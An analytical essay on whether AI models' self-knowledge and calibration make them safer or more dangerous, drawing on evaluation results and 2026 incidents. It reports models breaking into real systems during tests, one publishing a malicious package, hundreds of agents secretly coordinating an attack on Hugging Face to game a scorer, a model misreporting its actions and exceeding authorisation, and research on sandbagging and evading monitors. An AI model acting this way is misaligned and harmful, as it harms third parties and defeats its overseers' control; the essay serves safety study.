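The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a longer test called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

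In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Some of those might have succeeded with more tokens, since AISI limited each attempt to 100 million and found that the model was still making progress up to that limit.

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in ten attempts between about 50% and nearly 100%.

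A month later, a newer version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This doubled the single-attempt success rate to 60%, which gives a 99.99% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The ten-attempt figure barely rose because it was already close to 100%. The single-attempt rate would matter far more to an attacker who gets only one chance at a target.

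Real attackers also can't restore a network to its original state after each failure. AISI notes that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of getting the attacker permanently locked out, the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 97% to 46%. An agent that noticed a failing attempt early and withdrew quietly would do better than that, but AISI's test didn't reward this skill. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would start to reward it.

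The 97% figure is fair in one respect. An intruder can easily confirm that it has taken over a network by logging in to other machines, so it doesn't need an outside checker to identify the successful attempt.

Long tests like this one also indirectly measure some self-correction. A model that invents a password in step 9 and never notices won't get to step 32, so an agent that completes the whole attack has either avoided serious errors or recovered from them. A factual quiz can't show this, which is a good reason to take these scores seriously as evidence about unsupervised work.

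### When success is hard to recognise

A pass@k score is much more misleading when the person using the model can't tell which attempt worked. Suppose a malicious group asks a model for ten plans for a long laboratory project, and each has a 30% chance of being sound. The group has the resources to try only one, and picks it at random from the plans the model predicts will work.

| What the model says | Chance that the group picks a sound plan |
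|---|---|
| Every plan will work | 30% |
| 64% of the sound plans and 36% of the bad ones will work | 43% |
| 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the bad ones will work | 66% |
| Only the sound plans will work | 97% |

The model in the second row has an AUROC of 0.64, the highest in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment. In every row, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten plans is sound, and an evaluation that counts any success would give all four models the same score. (In reality, ten plans from one model would probably share some mistakes, so all the figures except the first would be lower.)

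In this example, a model could therefore go from 43% to 66% just by getting better at judging its own plans, with no change in its pass@10 score. This would make it considerably more useful to someone who couldn't check the plans.

### Where honesty counted in Astra's assessment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much severe harm they could enable in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Its two levels are High and Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

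The results on hallucination are in a separate chapter of the system card. OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did both substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce hallucinations, so the results don't measure how often Astra hallucinates in ordinary use. The chapter has no measure of calibration.

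Results on honesty and on holding back appear in the chapter on alignment:

- In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI counted false claims about finished actions, checks and access to tools. Sol made four times as many as Astra at the highest reasoning setting.
- When a task called for web search but the search tool was missing, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often.
- In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. With a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%.

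OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. An automated monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of the tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories it flagged less often for Astra.

None of these results contributed to the capability ratings. OpenAI cites alignment later in the card, when it explains why its safeguards are sufficient, because a model that respects limits is less likely to attack something on its own initiative. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model that reports its failures honestly is also more useful to a criminal who has got past its refusals.

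#### Biology

OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology measure whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems that a novice would struggle with. They reward knowledge, so a model that gets more facts right will score higher. But like an ordinary quiz, they score a false answer the same as "I don't know".

Refusals complicate this further. Astra got 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold. OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, because it had trained the model to withhold such information, and the score rose to 90%. These scores are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its calculations, which would give a score of 86%.

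Both adjustments are sensible ways to estimate the knowledge hidden by a model's refusals, but they depend on recognising why the model declined. If a future model often declined because it was unsure, testers who mistook this for a safety refusal would credit it with dangerous knowledge it didn't have.

In another test, which OpenAI is now retiring, a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Astra scored 0%, while picking one protein at random would score about 20%. Astra may have named several proteins each time, named none, or chosen badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

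One of the biology tests does reward good judgement of uncertainty. The model follows an experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria evolve together with small pieces of bacterial DNA, and must give a probability to every mutation that might appear next. OpenAI scores it on the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the mutations that did appear. With natural logarithms, a mutation given a 1% chance scores 4.6, and one given a 0.01% chance scores 9.2. Lower scores are better, and Astra's 13.13 was much worse than the 9.40 that OpenAI uses as a preliminary threshold for Critical. But the test concerns uncertainty about biology, and the model can write a program to calculate the probabilities, so it may do well and still be poor at judging whether its own work is sound.

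When SecureBio tested for help with evading biosecurity screening, one response from a version of Astra without the usual refusals was the first it had seen get full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts still had concerns about the response's efficiency and reliability, and were uncertain whether it would work in practice. A malicious user without such experts would have had only the model's output to judge by.

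#### Hacking

OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". To test this, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no ideas of their own. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours.

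OpenAI had supplied the software, so the first result was probably the testers' mistake. But the case shows that human checking is useful even when a model works alone. An operator who didn't know about the missing protections might have tried the first attack on a real target and failed. OpenAI doesn't report whether Astra had noticed that the protections were missing.

Automatic checkers can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public checker for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, couldn't accurately trace which part of the code was at fault, so it added an AI agent to audit each solution. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from its training data instead. OpenAI believes that such memorized flaws may have inflated the model's perfect score.

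#### AI research

To evaluate AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), below OpenAI's unpublished threshold for High.

Astra's score would be the same whether it had said it couldn't fix the other nine bugs or claimed to have fixed them. But if it claimed to have fixed everything, a research team would have to check all 41 bugs instead of concentrating on those nine.

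Another of these tests, MLE-Bench Revised, gives agents feedback that makes up for poor self-knowledge. Agents build machine-learning systems for 72 competition problems, and each agent can submit up to three solutions and see how they score on the hidden test data. This is realistic for a competition, but most research offers no such feedback. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agents had to judge their own research.

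OpenAI cites test scores and the limited scale of the tasks as its reasons for rating Astra below High. It doesn't mention fabrication, overconfidence or poor judgement. This omission is a little surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises concerns about failure rates and OpenAI's own researchers often stepped in on longer tasks.

### Anthropic's comparisons between models

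Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the areas the company assessed under the policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model.

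Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 two months later. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

Comparing a new model with an older one saves a lot of work, but it could miss an improvement in self-knowledge. If two models solved the same share of hacking tasks, but only the newer one could tell which of its attacks had worked, they would look equally capable unless testers had also measured that ability.

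Anthropic has at least once counted a model's poor self-knowledge as a reason for lower risk, when it assessed whether Mythos Preview might act covertly against its developers. The same weakness would make the model less useful to a human attacker who needed to act unnoticed, so it seems relevant to misuse ratings too.

### A test of both

Testers could measure self-knowledge with many of the tasks they already have, by recording what the agent believes about each attempt as well as whether it succeeds:

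1. Before it starts, the agent states its chance of success and may decline the task.
2. It works alone, and a checker records the result without revealing it.
3. The agent then reports success, failure or doubt, gives a probability, and lists the findings it relied on, such as which passwords work.
4. After several attempts, it chooses the one it would use.

The first new score would be the success rate of the attempts the agent chose. In the laboratory example, this would be 30% for the worst judge and 97% for the best. The gap between this score and pass@k would show how much of the usual result depends on the checker. Testers could also have a skilled person choose between the same attempts, to see how much an attacker would gain by hiring an expert.

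Evaluators could calculate calibration and AUROC from the probabilities that agents state, and count false reports of success. Suppose two agents each succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, so an ordinary evaluation would score both at 30%. The first agent reports success every time, and the second reports it for 27 of its successes and 14 of its failures. An operator would have to check 100 results from the first agent to find 30 successes, but only 41 from the second to find 27.

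Testers would need tasks in which an agent can plausibly believe it has succeeded when it hasn't. The browser attack is a good example, since a careful agent might have reported doubt about whether it would work on the public release. Capture-the-flag tasks would make almost any model look good at recognising success, because an agent that finds a flag usually knows it has succeeded.

The test would also need many more attempts than AISI's. AUROC compares each success with each failure, so three successes and seven failures give only 21 pairs. ExploitGym, another of OpenAI's hacking tests, has 869 challenges, which would be enough for useful estimates if the model solved a fair number of them.

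A false report of success could mean that the agent was overconfident or that it was lying. It would mislead an attacker either way, but a developer would have to fix the two problems differently. OpenAI has a monitor that looks for overstated confidence and false claims of success in an agent's reasoning and actions. Running it on the same attempts might help distinguish overconfidence from lying.

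Barkan and colleagues propose extending their experiments by asking models to predict their success in tests where they try to write code with harmful behaviour that a monitor won't detect. This would show how reliably a model can identify a real opportunity to escape control, and researchers could combine the results with mathematical models of the threat to estimate the risk. The proposal covers only predictions, while the test described above also covers a model's reports after the task, which matter more to a human operator choosing between finished results.

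A model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions, although the two matched fairly well in the work-contract experiment. Letting the agent decline tasks in the joint test is still worthwhile, because its choices provide a second measure of its confidence that doesn't rely on the numbers it gives.

### Could the test make models more dangerous?

One objection is that measuring this ability would help developers improve it. The training method of Damani and colleagues needs only a stated confidence and a record of whether the answer was right, and the joint test would produce both. A developer could use thousands of scored hacking attempts to train a model to predict which attacks will work. Even without this training, a public ranking would give companies a reason to compete on the score, as they already do on hallucination.

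Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve self-knowledge anyway. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. If such skills carry over from office work to hacking, models will acquire them whether or not anyone tests for them in hacking, and refusing to test would only leave developers and governments less informed.

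It isn't clear how far self-knowledge carries over from one kind of task to another. In the question-answering experiments, models kept much of their ability to rank answers on new kinds of tasks, but their calibration got worse. If self-knowledge in hacking requires training on hacking tasks, the objection becomes much stronger, though mainly against using the test for training, since measuring a finished model doesn't require training it on those tasks.

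Developers can keep testing separate from training. OpenAI built one of its alignment tests only after it finished training Astra, and it shares the details of its biological threat scenarios only with selected outside experts. A developer could do the same with the joint test and publish only whether the results changed its risk rating. AISI could also run the test itself and give companies their scores without the tasks or the records of individual attempts, which would leave them very little to train on.

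## Does better self-knowledge make an AI system safer or more dangerous?

People who worry that testing self-knowledge could make models more dangerous assume that self-knowledge is a hazard. Others see it as mainly a safety feature, because an agent that knows it is likely to fail can stop, ask for help or report its doubts before it causes an accident.

As in the earlier example of the editor, a person could then prevent most of the mistakes by checking only the doubtful cases, even if the agent got no better at the work.

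The case that self-knowledge makes an AI system safer is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. When Codex deleted users' home folders, it had misjudged what a command would do. An agent that doubted the command could have tried it on an empty folder first. A habit of checking doubtful commands would also cover mistakes that developers hadn't foreseen.

This works only if the agent recognises the problem and then holds back. In several incidents in 2026, an agent failed to do one of the two.

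### What Anthropic's models believed

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs, all capture-the-flag exercises, into three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left them with access.

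We know what the models "believed" only from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain their actions.

In four of the runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and assumed it was the target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

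Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for actors in the exercise.

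The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 is the best example of harm that calibration could reduce, because the model considered the right explanation and dismissed it too confidently. Suppose winning the exercise earns one point and releasing malicious software on the real internet loses 100. The model should then publish the package only if it is more than 99% sure it is in a simulation. With even a 5% chance that the internet was real, it should have stopped or looked for more evidence. It had plenty of evidence. It needed an email account to publish the package, and getting one took so much effort that Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised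 the internet was real.

This kind of calibration differs from predicting success at a task. Mythos 5 could carry out the attack, but it was mistaken about its surroundings. A model could predict its own test scores perfectly and still make this mistake, so experiments on such predictions are only indirect evidence about how to prevent it.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is much weaker evidence that better self-knowledge makes an AI system safer, because the model correctly concluded that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic argues that models that did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, which would be another false belief. But its more detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs and doesn't explain the other two.

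The research model did what the safety case predicts, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees the three incidents as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that they were not a controlled comparison.

### What OpenAI's agents believed

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

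Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A month later, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. They found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

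Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. At most six of all the agents considered alerting a human, and none did. A few refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they checked only 10 to 30 of them to see whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. The exact figures may therefore be inaccurate, but the broad conclusion is fairly secure because OpenAI quotes similar reasoning in its own account.

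The agents were also often right that they couldn't solve their tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agent that started the board had concluded, apparently correctly, that the software flaw it was supposed to use could never give it the answer. According to the safety case, an agent that realises this should stop and say so, but these agents looked for ways to cheat. An overconfident agent might have kept trying the intended solution and left Hugging Face alone.

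A false belief also helped cause the attack. The agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task without solving it, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the agents could have submitted those answers and got full marks. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer. An AI classifier found this motive, often alongside others, in 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Better knowledge of the scorer would probably have prevented much of the attack, but only because the agents would have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

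### What calibration could have prevented

| | What the reasoning showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognised that the target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Published the package |
| Anthropic's research model, one run | Recognised late that the target was real | Stopped |
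| OpenAI's agents | Often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Most continued |

An agent considering a risky action has to estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and it has to give that harm enough weight. Calibration helps only with the estimate. In the example with the 100-point penalty, a better estimate would have changed what Mythos 5 should do. But an agent that gave no weight to harming strangers would publish the package however likely it was that the internet was real.

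The OpenAI agents did weigh risks to their own work. One considered tampering with the scoring program. It estimated the chance that this would help at under 5% and the risk of failing its task at perhaps over 20%, and it dropped the idea, which protected its own score. Better estimates would have helped such an agent choose which cheats to try as well as avoid accidents.

In response, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could teach a model to stop when it accurately predicts that it will fail. OpenAI hasn't yet published evidence of how well the training works in a situation as tempting as the one on the message board.

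### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra showed that an agent can become better at finishing tasks while becoming worse at respecting limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without asking.

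NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that she considers it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also rarely gave up.

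A model may give up less often because it has become better at recognising which hard tasks it can finish, or because it keeps going when it should stop. A test that counts only finished tasks would reward both.

These reports draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article and don't include data on how often GPT-6.1 Astra invents facts or how well calibrated it is. They therefore can't show that a more factually reliable model was less restrained, but they do show why factual reliability doesn't guarantee restraint. A model might answer every question about European history correctly and still use an outside service without permission. It might also misreport its actions despite having accurate information about them, and better factual knowledge wouldn't fix that.

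Accuracy and restraint can also improve together. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI described it as better at staying within its authorised scope. AgentAbstain found that some model families became better at holding back as they improved, while others became worse. Developers therefore have to measure restraint separately for each new model.

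### How better predictions could help an agent gain resources

A companion post to the paper by Barkan and colleagues, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, sets out how self-knowledge could increase danger. Its main example is an agent trying to acquire resources, which the post models as accepting or declining paid contracts, much like those in the paper's experiment. With p as the agent's chance of completing a contract:

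expected profit = p × reward − (1 − p) × cost of failure

Accepting pays if p is greater than cost ÷ (reward + cost), which gives the 50% threshold in that experiment.

The average profit over all the contracts on offer depends on how well the agent chooses. Let s be the share of contracts it can complete, a the share of those that it accepts, and b the share of the contracts it can't complete that it accepts anyway:

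average profit = s × a × reward − (1 − s) × b × cost

The table shows the average profit per contract offered to three invented agents with the same skill, when the reward and the cost are both $1.

| Share of contracts the agent can complete | Accepts everything | Accepts 60% of those it can complete and 40% of the others | Accepts only those it can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |
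| 50% | $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $0.80 | $0.50 | $0.90 |

An AI system that judges its own skill perfectly makes a profit in every row, but one that judges it poorly gains from being selective only when it can complete about half the contracts. If it can complete only 10% of them, it would do better to decline them all, and if it can complete 90%, it would do better to accept them all.

The post tested this using real models' predictions of their success on short Python tasks. The models only gave probabilities. The researchers applied the rule for accepting contracts and adjusted for differences in skill so that each model could complete half the tasks. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every contract and earned nothing. When the researchers chose the best cut-off using its actual results, its profit rose to about $0.10 per contract. Like the weak judge in the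 table, the models beat chance only when the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for them.

If an agent has harmful goals, or works for somebody who does, the extra money could pay for more computing power or more attacks. But turning down contracts it would fail also prevents accidents. When an agent can complete half the contracts it is offered, it fails at 50 of every 100 if it accepts them all, and at none if it judges its own ability perfectly. In this model, self-knowledge makes an agent more effective, which would appeal to an honest company as much as to a criminal, so whether it is dangerous depends on what the agent is trying to do.

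The post also estimates how much overconfidence would expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. If Claude Opus 4 had tried to match GPT-4.1's score, it would have scored well below GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. This protection disappears when a model can solve every question, so the post recommends including very hard questions in tests that regulators rely on. The post's third scenario, in which an AI tries to evade human oversight, suggests that even the limited self-knowledge of the models tested could noticeably improve the AI's chances.

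As in the paper, more capable models were not generally better at any of this. Across three model families and three situations, the post found an upward trend in only one of the nine cases, in which newer Claude models seemed to be getting better at hitting a chosen test score. Like the paper, the post tested old models without hidden reasoning. It also tested only the models' predictions and gave them no real opportunity to acquire resources or evade oversight.

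### The net effect

Better self-knowledge could reduce accidents and still increase total harm if people respond by leaving much more work unchecked. The total depends on four quantities:

expected harm = unsupervised tasks × error rate × loss per error + harm that does not come from error

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 unsupervised tasks a month, the agent gets 5% wrong, and each error costs $20. Errors then cost $1,000 a month. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and the number of unsupervised tasks grows to 20,000, errors cost $2,000 a month, so the harm from error doubles even though each task is much safer.

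Harm that doesn't come from error can grow faster than harm from errors. Suppose a system deliberately breaches a limit in one task in 10,000, and each breach costs $5,000. If its workload grows from 1,000 to 20,000 tasks a month, the expected monthly cost of breaches rises from $500 to $10,000. With errors, whose cost rises from $1,000 to $2,000, the total rises from $1,500 to $12,000. If better training also makes breaches ten times rarer, they cost $1,000 a month at the higher workload, and the total is $3,000.

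The calculation leaves out what would have happened to the other 19,000 tasks. If people had done them with a 1% error rate and the same loss per error, their mistakes would have cost $3,800 a month. Adding the agent's $1,000 brings the total to $4,800, so handing everything to the better agent would reduce harm from error by more than half. The doubling is a real increase only if nobody would have done the extra tasks otherwise, or if somebody would have checked them. The same comparison offsets harm from deliberate breaches only if people would commit them too.

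Researchers have measured parts of this equation, but not enough to calculate the total.

The studies of delegation do not count unsupervised tasks. Anthropic has published how often users approve actions automatically and how long Claude works without interruption, but neither figure measures how much work takes effect unchecked. It is also unclear how much more work people leave unchecked when a system makes fewer errors. Harm from error rises only if unsupervised work grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and no study has compared the two.

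Error rates are the best-measured part of this question, though mostly on tests with clear answers. The leading model's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from about 31% to about 5% in a year, but the questions changed during that time. An agent's errors in real work could fall much more slowly.

There are almost no measurements of the loss per error. Incident reports describe exceptional cases, such as the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package. A typical loss might be an hour spent correcting a spreadsheet. Self-knowledge could lower the average loss if agents became more cautious before actions they couldn't undo, while delegation could raise it if people gave agents more important work.

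Harm that doesn't come from error is the hardest to estimate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic's models had been told to hack, their usual safeguards were off, and in at least one run the cause was a false belief. OpenAI says its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Calculating a rate from such logs would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents performed.

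### Can rules limit delegation?

The company in the example could limit its harm from error with rules that don't depend on the model's self-knowledge. If it let unsupervised work grow only fivefold instead of twentyfold, a tenfold fall in the error rate would halve the harm. It could also limit the loss per error by requiring a person to approve every payment above $1,000, however reliable the agent became.

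There is some evidence that safeguards would have helped. OpenAI had systems that monitored its models' reasoning, but didn't run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems they could attack. Both companies made these judgements after they knew what had gone wrong, so the safeguards might do less well against an unfamiliar problem.

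But both companies already had limits in place. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified software flaw and had set up a technical barrier to keep them off the internet. The agents ignored the instruction and found gaps in the barrier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company then missed several signs of trouble. One of its teams had already noticed agents using a message board in late May.

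A technical barrier can stop an agent that disobeys written instructions. But barriers have gaps, and agents will find more of them as they get better at hacking. In September, even after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI paused training, testing and other work that let its most capable models use tools.

The pauses and the shelved release show that a company can restrict a capable model even when this is expensive. But OpenAI did so after a public incident, and strict rules may be harder to keep after a long period without one. Under one of its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If models improve and nearly every alert is false, the company will have a strong commercial reason to relax that rule.
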